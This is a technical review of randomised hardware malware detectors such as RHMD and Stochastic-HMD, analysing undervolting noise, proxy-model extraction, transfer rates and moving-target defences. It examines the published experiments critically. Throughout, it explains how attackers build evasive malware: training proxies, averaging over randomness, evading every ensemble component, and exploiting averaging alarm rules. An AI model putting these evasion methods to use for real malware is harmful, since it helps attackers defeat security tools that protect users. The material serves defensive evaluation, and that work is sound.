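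The vote is also a useful proxy for evasion. A sample that evades it must evade at least two of the three classifiers, so it has at least a two-thirds chance of evading a single decision of the target. A sample that evades a copy of one classifier is guaranteed only a one-third chance, although it may also evade the others. These figures assume that the proxy also reproduces the vote on altered programs.

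The 10% error is below the 13.3% minimum in the restated theorem. One could object that the theorem assumes each classifier is the most accurate in its class. A perfect majority vote can't belong to any of these classes, because the defender would have used it if it did.

A small change to the example answers this objection. Suppose each pair of classifiers is wrong together on a separate 10% of inputs, where the third classifier is right. Each classifier is then wrong on 20% of inputs, and any two still disagree on 20%, so copying one still gives an error of 13.3%. The majority vote is wrong on 30% of inputs, so it is less accurate than any single classifier. It can therefore belong to one of the classes without the defender choosing it, but its copying error is still only 10%.

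Khasawneh and colleagues argue that an attacker who looks beyond the detector's own classes of model would need exponentially more samples, but they don't give a calculation. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* cites a result in which the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how complex a class of models is. The VC dimension of a vote among three linear classifiers is a modest multiple of a single classifier's, so the attacker would not need exponentially more data, though finding the best vote may take much more computation.

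### When the boundary moves

Even an attacker with a perfect copy of the target's usual boundary can fail if the boundary moves before the detector classifies the sample. If a linear detector adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of τ to each feature, the noise in its score has a standard deviation of τ × ‖*w*‖, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of the weight vector. A sample's chance of evading then depends only on its margin divided by this standard deviation.

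If a sample's noiseless score is one standard deviation below the threshold, it evades a single decision 84% of the time, and at two standard deviations this rises to 98%. A sample just below the threshold evades about 50% of the time.

A single noisy decision therefore gives only limited protection against a good proxy. If the proxy always predicts the target's more common label, even on altered programs, every sample that evades the proxy has at least a 50% chance of evading one decision of the target. A transfer rate below 50% for single decisions means the proxy predicts the target's more common label incorrectly on some altered samples.

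Noise can also help the attacker. In the worked example with two linear detectors, a sample that barely evaded the proxy was still 0.3 on the malware side of the target's threshold. A deterministic target would always detect this sample, but if the target's score had noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would evade a single decision 16% of the time. Noise lowers the chance of evasion for samples past the target's boundary and raises it for samples that fall short. For single decisions, it therefore tends to reduce high transfer rates and increase low ones.

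Islam and colleagues also expect a varying model to confuse the attacker with random input gradients. But in a two-step attack, the attacker follows the proxy's gradient, which stays the same. For a linear detector with noise in its features, the target's gradient also stays the same, because the noise changes the score but not the weights.

#### Switching to a different model

A defender who switches between models can move the boundary much further. Khasawneh and colleagues illustrate this with two detectors whose decision boundaries cross. Malware evades both only if it falls in the region that both label benign, and this region shrinks as the detectors become more different. If malware built to evade the attacker's proxy crosses only one of the boundaries, the other detector can still catch it.

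In Vorobeychik and Li's model, a sample built to evade classifier *i* always evades *i*, and evades another classifier *j* with probability 1 − *D*ᵢⱼ, where *D*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of inputs on which the two disagree. If a detector picks between two classifiers with equal probability, and they disagree on 20% of inputs, the sample evades a single decision with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%. They acknowledge that this calculation assumes altered samples have the same distribution as ordinary inputs. Real evasive samples often sit near the boundary of the model the attacker used, where another model is more likely to disagree, so the formula may underestimate how much protection randomness provides.

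*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* suggests that randomness in training can reduce transfer. The researchers retrained a model with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and other random choices. Attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time when built on one model and used against the other, compared with 90% when built directly against the target. Retraining alone had moved the decision boundary enough to stop most of these small changes from working.

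But each of these models always gives the same answer to the same file, so the protection came from keeping the exact model secret. When the attacker trained several models and built samples against all of them, the success rate approached that of a direct attack. An experiment on a randomised detector therefore needs a comparison with a secret deterministic one to show how much of the reduction in transfer comes from the randomness.

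### Several decisions about one program

Randomness can have a much larger effect when a program has to pass many decisions. Suppose a hardware detector makes ten decisions about a program, each with fresh noise in the score, and raises an alarm if any decision is "malware". A sample with a margin of one standard deviation passes each decision about 84% of the time, but it passes all ten only about 18% of the time (0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). With a margin of two standard deviations, it passes all ten about 79% of the time.

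Other rules give very different results for the same detector and the same samples:

| Rule for ten decisions | Evasion with a margin of one standard deviation | Evasion with a margin of two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if any decision is malware | 18% | 79% |
| Alarm if at least three are malware | 80% | 99.9% |
| Alarm if at least five are malware | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
| Alarm if the average score reaches the threshold | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

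Averaging the scores helps the attacker because the noise largely cancels out, which makes the randomised detector close to deterministic. The average of ten independent scores has a standard deviation about 3.2 times smaller than that of a single score, so a margin of one standard deviation becomes a margin of 3.2. With 1,500 windows, the noise shrinks by a factor of almost 39, and a margin of a tenth of a single score's standard deviation is enough to evade the detector almost every time.

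Khasawneh and colleagues propose averaging the decisions from several windows to make up for the low accuracy of their individual classifiers. They also argue that evasion is difficult because malware has to go undetected in one window after another. That argument applies if a single suspicious window can raise the alarm, but under averaging, malware can be flagged in some windows and still pass.

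The alarm rule matters just as much for a detector that switches between two models. Suppose a sample always evades one model and never evades the other, and the detector chooses between them with equal probability in each window. If a single suspicious window out of ten raises the alarm, the sample evades detection in one run out of 1,024 on average. If the alarm requires at least six suspicious windows, the sample evades detection 62% of the time. A sample that both models label benign always evades detection under either rule.

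#### The cost in false alarms

The any-alarm rule also flags more benign programs, because the same noise affects them. A benign program with a margin of one standard deviation sets off an alarm 82% of the time, as does malware with the same margin.

A switching detector has a similar problem, because over a long run it accumulates the false alarms of all its models. If one of its two models wrongly flags a benign program every time, the any-alarm rule will almost certainly flag that program within ten windows. Two models that each flag 7% of benign programs could together flag up to 14%.

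An operator could get part of the gain from an any-alarm rule by using a stricter threshold instead. With ten noisy decisions, the rule catches half of the samples that have a margin of 1.5 standard deviations. A deterministic detector with its threshold lowered by that amount would also start catching samples at that margin, but the change from evasion to detection would be sudden rather than gradual. A fair comparison must give both detectors the same false-alarm rate for whole programs.

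The attacker can respond by moving the sample further past the boundary. To evade 1,500 independent noisy decisions about 95% of the time, a sample needs a margin of about four standard deviations of the noise. In the worked example with two linear detectors, the attacker needed a step of 0.84 to reach the target's boundary. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, the required step would grow by 80%, to about 1.51. A step that long may be easy for some programs and impossible for others, so the defence works best when the attacker has little room for further alterations.

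#### Decisions that aren't independent

All the figures for ten decisions assume that the detector draws independent noise each time. If it draws the noise once and keeps it for the whole program, a sample with a margin of one standard deviation passes either all ten decisions or none, so it evades the any-alarm rule 84% of the time instead of 18%. If half the noise variance is common to all ten windows and the rest is independent, the sample evades the rule about 46% of the time. These calculations also assume that the noiseless score is the same in every window, but a real program's behavior changes as it runs.

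Faults caused by a low supply voltage may not be fully independent. Islam and colleagues explain that whether an operation fails depends partly on the numbers it processes, the circuit's previous outputs and the temperature. They say timing errors should be systematic for a given chip, voltage and temperature. A program that repeats the same activity could therefore produce similar faults in successive windows, and the temperature may barely change between them. Their security tests used software to inject faults at random according to an error distribution, so the tests can't measure how strongly faults on a real chip would be correlated.

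## What the experiments on hardware malware detectors found

Researchers have tested two ways of making a hardware malware detector random. RHMD, which Khasawneh and colleagues built in 2017, chooses one of several detectors at random for each detection window. Stochastic-HMD, which Islam and colleagues first described in 2021, runs a single neural network at a voltage so low that some of its multiplications fail. The two teams share a member, and both report that randomness stopped most evasive malware. The results for Stochastic-HMD are more complete. The share of evasive malware that transferred fell from as much as 84% to between 4% and 10%, but these figures come from simulated faults, and the one real processor the researchers measured produced faults far less often.

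### RHMD

Khasawneh and colleagues first attacked deterministic detectors. They used 60% of their programs to train the detectors, 20% to train the attacker's proxies and 20% for testing. A neural-network proxy copied the logistic-regression detectors with less than 1% error. The researchers then used the proxy to choose instructions they could add to the malware without changing what the malware did. Most of the altered malware evaded the logistic-regression detector and ran only about 10% slower. Against a neural-network detector, a slightly heavier alteration succeeded 80% of the time. Adding instructions at random didn't help, so the attack depended on what the proxy had learned.

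Retraining the detectors on evasive malware helped only temporarily. The logistic-regression detector learned to catch evasive malware but missed more of the ordinary malware as a result. The neural network could catch both, but the researchers then copied the retrained network and evaded it. After seven generations of retraining and evasion, the network could no longer separate malware from benign programs.

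RHMD combines simple detectors instead of retraining a complex one. Each detector uses one of three feature sets (instructions, memory addresses or processor events) and one of two window lengths, 10,000 or 5,000. The largest version has six detectors and selects among them at random with equal probability. Without an attack, its accuracy is the average of the six, so choosing at random lowers accuracy by the difference between the best detector's accuracy and that average. Adding three detectors to a small open-source processor increased its area by 1.72% and its power use by 0.78%.

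The more detectors RHMD had, the harder it was to copy. When it had six, the attacker's proxies had an error of about 25%, even though the attacker knew all the candidate features. Even the best possible copy would have some of that error, because no proxy can predict which detector RHMD will randomly choose.

Khasawneh and colleagues show the evasion results in a chart without printed values. They report that the altered malware could no longer evade detection, and that adding more detectors improved detection further. An attacker who knows every detector in the set can still evade them all, but their threat model excludes such an attacker.

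The experiment doesn't separate the effect of random switching from the effect of using more features. The attacker's alterations targeted the instruction features, but four of the six detectors use other features. Suppose altered malware always evades the two instruction detectors, and each of the other four still catches it in 90% of windows. RHMD would then miss it in 40% of windows, while a deterministic detector using only memory features would miss it in 10%. A vote among the same six detectors would have been a useful comparison, but Khasawneh and colleagues didn't test one. They argue that an attacker could copy and evade such a vote because it is deterministic.

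### Faults from a lower voltage

Stochastic-HMD gets its randomness from undervolting, which lowers the supply voltage without slowing the clock. Islam and colleagues measured the resulting faults on an Intel i7-5557U, a laptop processor. They lowered the voltage one millivolt at a time while repeating the same operation on the same numbers. Multiplications began to fail between 103 and 145 millivolts below the normal voltage, depending on the numbers. Additions, subtractions and bitwise operations never failed, probably because their circuits are simpler and faster. Faulty products always had the correct sign and lowest eight bits.

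When the researchers multiplied the same two numbers repeatedly, different bits failed on different runs. This is good evidence that the faults are truly random, but faults in successive windows could still be correlated, because only some pairs of numbers can produce faults at any given voltage.

For the security tests, Islam and colleagues wrote software to use in place of this processor. The software inserts wrong results into the neural network's arithmetic, following the error pattern they expected from undervolting. The network has 50 inputs, which count types of instruction, and 50 hidden units. It works the same way in the 2021 preprint, in a short workshop paper (Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, *Enhancing Hardware Malware Detectors’ Security through Voltage Over-scaling*) and in the final version, which they presented at the DAC conference in 2023.

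All three papers use 3,000 malicious and 600 benign programs. The preprint divides them into four equal parts and trains the target on two of them. The 2023 paper divides them into three parts, for training the target, training the proxy and testing. Both rotate the parts so that each serves in every role. Yet both report agreement rates of 86.0% and 75.5% against the randomised target. Different splits would be unlikely to give rates that match to a tenth of a point, so the 2023 paper may reuse the earlier results, or one of the two papers may describe its split incorrectly.

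If the programs were split into four parts, the better proxy's advantage may have come from having twice as much training data. Three equal parts would have given each proxy 1,200 programs, ruling out that explanation.

### Results at a 10% fault rate

Islam and colleagues trained three kinds of proxy on the target's answers, using either the target's own training programs or a separate set. The 2023 paper gives these results for a deterministic target and for the same network with a fault rate of 10%:

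| Proxy | Training programs | Agreement, deterministic target | Agreement, randomised target | Transfer, deterministic target | Transfer, randomised target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Target's own | 99% | 86% | 84% | 5.85% |
| Neural network | Separate | 99% | 75.5% | 81.2% | 4.17% |
| Logistic regression | Target's own | 92% | 76% | 72% | 9.7% |
| Logistic regression | Separate | 92% | 71% | 70.5% | 4.32% |
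| Decision tree | Target's own | 92% | 70% | 33% | 6.15% |
| Decision tree | Separate | 92% | 68% | 31.25% | 5.81% |

Islam and colleagues claim that Stochastic-HMD detects more than 94% of evasive malware. This holds for four of the six proxies. The detection rate is 90.3% against the logistic-regression proxy trained on the target's programs and 93.85% against the decision tree trained on the same programs. The average over all six is 94.0%.

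The fall is still very large, and chance can't explain it, since a test set of about 1,000 malware samples would give a margin of error of roughly 1.5 percentage points around a rate of 5.85%. The decision-tree results are harder to interpret because the attack described in the preprint follows the proxy's gradient, and a decision tree has no useful gradient. Neither paper explains how the researchers adapted the attack. The 2023 paper also doesn't give the size of the alterations.

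Against the deterministic target, transfer ranged from 31% to 84% depending on the proxy. Against the randomised target, all six results were between 4% and 10%, and the proxy with the highest agreement wasn't the best for evasion. These low rates are roughly what we would expect if the alterations had stopped working altogether, leaving only the malware that the detector misses anyway.

#### Lower than the ordinary miss rate

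The deterministic detector in the preprint missed 7.4% of unaltered malware, and five of the six transfer rates against the randomised detector were lower than that. Taken at face value, these figures mean that altering malware to evade the detector made it easier to catch, even though the added noise had made the detector less accurate overall.

The choice of denominator could produce this result. Islam and colleagues define transfer as the share of malware "designed to evade" the proxy that also evades the target. If they counted every altered sample, including those the proxy still detected, the rate would be too low. For example, if half the samples evaded the proxy and 12% of those evaded the target, dividing by all the samples would give 6%. They may also have started with malware that the target had already detected, which would exclude most of the samples it would miss even without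 alteration.

Alternatively, the alterations may actually have made the malware more suspicious. A badly trained proxy can lead the attacker to make changes that raise the target's score.

To settle this, the researchers would need to publish, for each sample, how often the target missed it before the alteration, whether the altered version evaded the proxy, and how often it evaded the target over repeated runs.

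#### Agreement below that of a constant answer

Noise limits how closely any proxy can match the target, but that limit is too high to explain an agreement rate of 75.5%. The deterministic detector misclassified 7.3% of programs, and a 10% fault rate raised that to about 9.3%. With only two labels, the two versions disagree only when exactly one is wrong, which can happen on at most about 16.6% of programs. An attacker's exact copy of the deterministic network would therefore agree with the randomised target at least 83% of the time.

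At least eight points of the shortfall must therefore come from the proxy. It may have memorised some of the target's random mistakes, or 900 to 1,200 programs may have been too few to average them out.

The agreement rates also look odd, because the proxy described earlier, which labels every program as malware, would match this randomised target at least 74% of the time (83.3% malware minus 9.3% errors). Three of the trained proxies matched it less often, at 71%, 70% and 68%, and the neural network trained on separate programs barely exceeded 74%.

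The workshop paper marks random guessing at 50%, which is correct for a coin flip but easy to beat with this mix of programs. The researchers may have measured agreement on single windows or on a balanced set, which would change the comparison. If they measured it on whole programs in the stated mix, several of the proxies had learned almost nothing useful, so their poor transfer is unsurprising.

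### A spoiled proxy or a moving boundary

Islam and colleagues attacked the deterministic target with malware built using a proxy trained on reliable answers, and the randomised target with malware built using a proxy trained on noisy answers. Because both the proxy and the target changed, the fall in transfer could come from the worse proxy, from the moving decision boundary, or from both.

Separating the two would take only two more tests. For the neural-network proxy trained on the target's own programs, the results would fill this table:

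| | Tested on the deterministic target | Tested on the randomised target |
|---|---|---|
| Malware built on a proxy with reliable labels | 84% | Not reported |
| Malware built on a proxy with noisy labels | Not reported | 5.85% |

If the first missing figure were close to 84%, the moving boundary alone would offer little protection, and an attacker with a good proxy could still evade detection. If it were close to 6%, the defence would work even against an attacker who had copied the network before the voltage was lowered. Islam and colleagues claim that the defence protects against malware built on an exact copy, but they don't report that test.

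As shown earlier, a proxy that correctly predicts the target's more common answer should produce malware that evades a single decision at least half the time. The transfer rate of 5.85% is far below that, so either the proxy was wrong about most of the altered samples or each sample had to pass many decisions.

The papers don't explain how the detector combines its decisions about individual windows to judge a whole program. But they measure how many windows pass before the detector catches a program, which suggests that one suspicious window may be enough. If so, a noisy detector could catch much more evasive malware but also raise more false alarms, as in the earlier examples with ten decisions.

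A simpler possible explanation is that the faults tend to raise the network's score, so the detector labels more programs as malware, just as it would with a lower threshold. Faults in the higher bits of a product can change it by a large amount, and these changes may not cancel out. Only a comparison at the same false-alarm rate could rule out this explanation.

### Why evasion rises again at higher fault rates

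According to the preprint, as the fault rate increases, evasion becomes more successful and the proxy agrees less with the target. This looks contradictory, because a worse proxy should make evasion harder.

Islam and colleagues attribute the rise in measured transfer to the detector's own loss of accuracy. This resolves the contradiction, because a less accurate detector misses some evasive malware without any help from the proxy. Their measurements of detection speed support this explanation. Within 500 windows, the detector found 85.7% of unaltered malware without faults, 84.4% at a fault rate of 10%, and 76.2% at 50%. Raising the fault rate from 10% to 50% let through about 8 percentage points more unaltered malware, and some of the rise in measured transfer presumably has the same cause.

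The average time to detection fell slightly, from 243 windows at a fault rate of zero to 234 at 30%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the detector improved. If the average includes only programs that the detector eventually caught, it can fall because the detector misses the hardest cases, which leaves them out of the average.

Islam and colleagues conclude that fault rates above 20% aren't practical. Transfer must drop steeply somewhere between fault rates of 0% and 10%, but the papers don't report transfer rates for that range, which is where the real processor operated.

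### Simulated faults and real ones

The deepest undervolting reported in the preprint's fault test was 115 millivolts. At that setting, the processor produced one wrong result in about 100,000 multiplications. The simulated fault rate of 10% is 10,000 times higher.

A single decision by the network takes about 2,550 multiplications (50 × 50 for the hidden layer and 50 for the output). The difference between the simulation and the processor is then easy to see:

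| | Fault rate | Expected faults per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10% | 255 |
| Processor, 2021 test | 0.001% | 0.026 |

At the rate measured in 2021, only about one decision in 39 would contain any fault, and even then the label might not change. The detector would be almost deterministic.

The 2023 test lowered the voltage further, to 130 millivolts below normal, at a lower clock speed. Only 55 of the product's 64 bits ever failed, and the highest failure rate for any bit was about 0.06%. Even if all 55 failed at that rate and never two at a time, at most 3.3% of multiplications would be wrong, a third of the simulated rate. The true figure could be as low as 0.06%, which would mean between one and two faults per decision.

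Lowering the voltage further might produce more faults, but in the preprint Islam and colleagues found that too large a drop crashed the system. They also couldn't tell whether the faults they saw came from memory or from the calculation. For these reasons, they used the processor to measure only memory, speed and power. Nobody has shown that a real undervolted processor can run this detector at a fault rate of 10%, or that evasive malware transfers less to the detector at the fault rates such a processor can reach.

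The 2023 paper links to the fault-injection software, so other researchers could at least repeat the simulation at lower rates. The most useful rates to test would be 0.001%, 0.06% and 3.3%, which the processor tests suggest.

### Accuracy and running costs

The importance of the two-point loss of accuracy, which Islam and colleagues call negligible, depends on whether the added errors fall on benign programs or malware. If they were all on benign programs, which make up only a sixth of the test set, the false-alarm rate would rise from 7% to 19%. If they were all on malware, the share of missed malware would rise from 7.4% to 9.8%. The papers plot both error rates but don't print their values.

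The Stochastic-HMD paper also compares its detector with four versions of RHMD and reports that Stochastic-HMD caught more than 53% of the evasive malware that the strongest version missed. The paper doesn't say how much that version missed, or make clear whether both detectors were tested on the same files. If they were, the comparison was unfair to RHMD, because the attacker had built those files to evade RHMD and not Stochastic-HMD.

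Stochastic-HMD takes less time and storage than RHMD because it needs only one model. It took 7 microseconds per decision, against 7.7 for an RHMD with two detectors, and used half the storage. In a separate hardware design, the two-detector RHMD needed about three times as many logic units as a single detector. This is consistent with the 1.72% that Khasawneh and colleagues reported, because they compared the added detectors with a whole processor.

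The papers report a power saving of around 15% compared with the same detector at normal voltage. Power falls roughly with the square of the voltage, so saving 15% takes a drop of about 90 millivolts from the normal 1.18 volts. That is slightly less than the smallest drop that produced a fault. The saving is therefore plausible, but it doesn't show that the detector was producing useful noise at the time. The saving also applies only while the detector is running, not to everything else the computer does.

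The power measurements extend down to 0.68 volts, half a volt below normal. Islam and colleagues don't explain how the processor kept working at that voltage when drops of 103 to 145 millivolts were enough to cause faults.

#### Calibration and temperature

Two processors of the same model can produce different numbers of faults at the same voltage, so the operator would have to calibrate each machine separately to add enough noise without ruining the detector's accuracy. Temperature also changes the fault rate, so the voltage would need continuous adjustment. The 2023 chart of faulty bits comes from one processor at 49°C, and the security tests don't include changes in temperature or errors in calibration.

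The voltage must also return to normal before other software runs on the same core, or that software may fail. Islam and colleagues suggest lowering it only while the detector makes a decision, or setting aside one core for the detector. They don't report how long the voltage takes to change, which matters because a decision lasts only 7 microseconds. They acknowledge that a model working with numbers very close to zero gets no protection, because the lowest bits never fail.

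#### Noise from software

A detector could generate its noise in software instead of by undervolting. Islam and colleagues found that adding pseudo-random noise after each multiplication made the detector about four times slower and raised its energy use to 5.7 times the original. With a hardware random-number generator, it was 62 times slower. They use these figures to argue for undervolting, but software noise lets the designer set the fault rate to exactly 10% on any processor, with no calibration and no risk of a crash, an advantage they don't discuss.

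Speed could still be a problem for either method. At 2.2 billion cycles per second and one instruction per cycle, a window of 10,000 instructions lasts about 4.5 microseconds. A detector that takes 7 microseconds to classify a window couldn't keep up, and one that takes 28 would fall much further behind.

### Whether current processors allow it

Islam and colleagues present undervolting as a defence that needs no new hardware. Intel has since restricted the voltage control it relies on, because attackers can use the faults that undervolting causes to corrupt protected calculations.

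Intel (2019) published a security advisory for its sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors after three groups of researchers reported that a privileged user could exploit the voltage settings. The resulting updates lock the voltage to its default. The experiments used a fifth-generation processor, which the advisory doesn't list. On tenth- and eleventh-generation laptops, whether the voltage can be changed depends on the manufacturer's BIOS, the software that starts the computer (Intel, *Unable to Undervolt or Change the Voltage Settings on My Laptop*).

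Intel processors from the twelfth generation onwards enforce a minimum voltage. According to Intel's *What Is Undervolt Protection and How Does It Affect Overclocking* (last reviewed in April 2026), this protection is on by default and stops software from lowering the voltage while the computer is running. Owners can turn it off only on some configurations designed for overclocking, and Intel advises against doing so. The laptop maker XMG says the twelfth-generation platform in its laptops lacks the voltage control used in these experiments.

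A BIOS may still let the owner set a lower voltage before the computer starts. That doesn't help Stochastic-HMD, which needs a low voltage for the detector and a normal one for everything else.

Processors from other companies may not be suitable either. Rabich tried the known undervolting attacks on AMD's Zen processors and concluded that they were an unlikely threat there. If attackers can't readily produce useful faults on these chips, a defender probably can't either.

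A manufacturer could still build the detector as a separate unit with its own voltage supply, as the preprint proposes. This would avoid the restrictions on software, but it would not protect computers that people already own.

Lowering a processor's voltage can save power without causing faults. In *SUIT*, Juffinger, Kalinin and colleagues (2024) designed a processor that runs at a lower voltage and switches back to a safe one when it reaches an instruction that might fail. Using measurements and simulations, they estimated an average efficiency gain of 20.8% with a performance loss of 3.79%. A deterministic detector could use the same technique to save power.

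### Other tests of noisy hardware

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the Stochastic-HMD experiments. Later work on RHMD, including *Efficient Hardware Malware Detectors That are Resilient to Adversarial Evasion* (Islam, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022), comes from the original researchers. Other groups have tested hardware noise, but on different tasks and usually without measuring transfer.

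*Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) reports that undervolting detected altered inputs at a rate above 90% for several attacks. The researchers found that its effectiveness varied between devices because different devices produced different errors, and they argue that this variation makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for the defence.

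In the closest recent experiment, *Faults That Fortify* (2026), researchers caused the faults during training, by lowering the voltage of the graphics processor. They then ran the finished image classifiers at normal voltage and gave the attacker full access to them. Noise in training might make a model more robust, but it doesn't make the model's answers random, so these results can't show whether a randomised detector reduces transfer.

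*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (2024) is more relevant because it studies noise from a real chip in use. These analog chips calculate with physical quantities that vary slightly each time. The researchers built some altered inputs with a software model of the chip and others with the chip itself, then tested both sets on the chip. The first method resembles a transferred attack, with the software model as the proxy.

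Inputs built on the chip were more effective than those built on a proxy, but they still succeeded less often than attacks on an ordinary digital processor. This suggests that the noise offered some protection against an attacker with direct access to the chip. These experiments didn't involve malware or a proxy trained only on the chip's outputs.

Recent research on hardware malware detectors has also tried defences that don't use hardware noise. In *Obfuscation-Resistant Hardware Malware Detection*, He, Fernandes and Sayadi use a denoising autoencoder against malware with disguised code. The autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reconstruct clean data from corrupted data. Their detector takes its features from performance counters, as does the commercial Intel technology that Microsoft's security software uses to detect ransomware. The Stochastic-HMD experiments instead used software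 traces that were identical on every run, so they also don't show how undervolting would interact with the natural variation in those counters.

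## Attackers who allow for the randomness

In the hardware experiments, the attackers treated a randomised detector much like a deterministic one. Islam and colleagues used the same two-step attack against both. An attacker who knew that the detector's answers varied would probably attack differently. Several randomised defences for images passed their designers' tests but failed when other researchers took the randomness into account.

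An attacker can average over the detector's random answers, look for malware that evades every model the detector might use, or keep submitting the same malware until it gets through. Defenders can test the detector against each of these attacks.

### Averaging over the random answers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. One of the six, by Xie and colleagues, transformed each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had written that randomisation made the network much more robust, but the new attack reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%.

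A gradient taken from a single run partly reflects that run's noise. The attacker can instead run the defence many times at each step and average the gradients. The average of the gradients is the gradient of the average loss, so the attacker optimises against the defence's typical behaviour. For this attack, the attacker must know the model and how it generates its randomness, but not the particular random values it will use.

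Suppose that adding an operation lowers a detector's score by 1 on average, but noise gives the measured effect a standard deviation of 3. In a single run, the operation will appear to raise the score 37% of the time. Averaging 100 runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.3, and the operation then appears to raise the score less than 0.1% of the time.

An attacker who sees only labels can repeat each query and keep the most common answer. If each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong only 0.9% of the time. Training a proxy for Stochastic-HMD on majority answers would show how much of the proxy-detector agreement lost to randomness an attacker could recover by making five times as many queries.

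*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, from 2022, describes checks for misleading gradients as a requirement in research on randomised defences. The usual checks come from five warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with access.
- Changes of unlimited size still fail to fool the model every time.
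- Random search finds evasions that the gradient missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not catch every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue that researchers had begun to treat it as sufficient anyway, and that a defence can pass all five checks without being robust.

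The list also needs adapting for malware. An attacker who can only add features may never evade a monotonic detector, so a failure with unlimited additions doesn't necessarily mean the test was weak. The first sign applies to direct attacks, so it doesn't cover the earlier result in which a single-step attack transferred better than a ten-step one.

### Evading every component

Averaging can make a detector that switches between models look safer than it is. Suppose the detector chooses between models A and B with equal probability, and a malware sample scores 1 above the threshold on both. Each unit of feature *b* lowers A's score by 1 and leaves B's unchanged, while feature *c* does the reverse. The attacker's change can have a total length of at most 1.2.

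The averaged gradient gives both features equal weight, so the attacker raises each by about 0.85 and evades neither model. Putting the whole change into *b* would evade A, and the malware would then get past the detector half the time. A researcher who tested only the averaging attack would report 0% evasion when 50% was possible.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove that the averaging attack can miss evasions in this way even when all the models are linear. Their attack takes the models one at a time, starting with the one the defence uses most often. It keeps a change only if the change doesn't raise the defence's average accuracy. For linear models with two labels, they prove that the attack always finds an evasion if one exists within the limit and every model classified the original input correctly.

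One published defence switches between two image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it kept 61.1% accuracy under the averaging attack, while a single adversarially trained network kept 45.7% under a standard attack, so switching seemed to add about 15 percentage points. Under the new attack, the defence kept only 40.7%, less than the single network. The same reversal occurred for all five network designs tested, under both limits on the size of changes.

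Restarting the averaging attack from ten random points didn't reveal the problem. When Dbouk and Shanbhag tried this, the defence appeared slightly more robust, at 63.0%. When they used the new attack to choose how often to switch, the best choice was to use the adversarially trained network every time.

Another of their tests used three models trained to have different weaknesses. Each model correctly classified about 87% of the inputs built to fool either of the others, so transfer between them was low. Against inputs built to fool only one model, a random choice among the three would have been right about 58% of the time. The new attack reduced accuracy to 14.9%, so it must often have found changes that fooled several models at once. Low transfer rates between a detector's models therefore don't rule out malware that evades all of them. The attacker in these tests had full access to every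 model, and an attacker relying on proxies might do worse.

#### What the RHMD researchers found

RHMD's threat model excludes an attacker who knows all its base detectors. Khasawneh and colleagues verified that such an attacker can evade RHMD, for example by evading the detectors one after another. The malware needs added instructions for every detector, which they say slows it considerably, though they give no figure. The slowdown could deter attackers who need their malware to run fast.

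The attacker that Khasawneh and colleagues do include could also train a separate proxy for each combination of features and window length, then keep only malware that evades all of these proxies. They tested only proxies trained to imitate the whole mixture, using either one set of features or all the sets combined.

They suggest that a future version could draw its detectors from a large collection of features and window lengths and keep changing the selection. The attacker would then have to evade many more possible detectors, or find out which were in use.

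### Moving-target defences for software detectors

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four moving-target defences on software detectors. These defences use several models and are supposed to keep changing how they reach an answer. In practice, some of them hardly changed at all:

| Defence | What it is supposed to change | What it did in the tests |
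|---|---|---|
| DeepMTD | Replaces a set of altered copies of one network when the system is idle | Gave almost entirely fixed answers |
| Morphence | Replaces its models after a set number of queries | Gave fixed answers between replacements |
| MTDeep | Chooses one of five neural networks for each answer | Always chose the same network |
| StratDef | Chooses among models of different types for each answer | Varied its answers to some inputs |

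Rashid and Such used the Android collections Drebin and AndroZoo, and SLEIPNIR, a collection of Windows programs. They balanced malicious and benign programs in each and attacked with about 230 malware samples per collection. They altered feature vectors and reversed any changes they judged would break the program, but didn't build or run the altered malware. Attackers could add features in all three collections, but could remove some only in the Android ones.

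No attacker knew that the target was a moving-target defence. Black-box attackers knew roughly what kind of features the detector used and saw only its labels. Grey-box attackers had the detector's training data and exact features but didn't know its models.

In the strongest transfer attack, the attacker used a decision tree, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine as proxies, and submitted only samples that evaded at least three of them. This applies the idea of evading every component, but the attacker doesn't need to know what the components are. In the query tests, the attacker kept adding features found in benign programs, and sometimes removing others, until the target classified the sample as benign or the attacker reached a limit.

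| | Drebin | AndroZoo | SLEIPNIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box transfer, average over attacks | 56% | 50.3% | 12.9% |
| Black-box transfer, highest result | 96.3% | 96.1% | 42.3% |
| Black-box queries, average over defences | 72% | 90.3% | 69% |
| Grey-box queries, average over defences | 84.6% | 79.6% | 91% |

Only the first two rows are transfer rates, with the samples that evaded the attacker's proxies as the denominator.

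Attacks transferred considerably more often when samples had to evade several kinds of proxy. On the Android data, attacks built with neural networks alone had transfer rates of around 50%, while the stronger attack exceeded 65% against most defences. On the Windows data, the best rates were about 10% for the neural-network attacks and 42% for the stronger attack. The attacker needed few queries to train the proxies. With about 100 programs of each class from AndroZoo, more than 80% of samples evaded nearly all the moving-target defences.

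Rashid and Such found that proxies trained on the target's answers sometimes worked better than proxies trained on its training data. They suggest that the answers revealed more about the target's behavior. This is only weak evidence against the claim that a changing target necessarily spoils the attacker's proxy, because most of these targets hardly changed.

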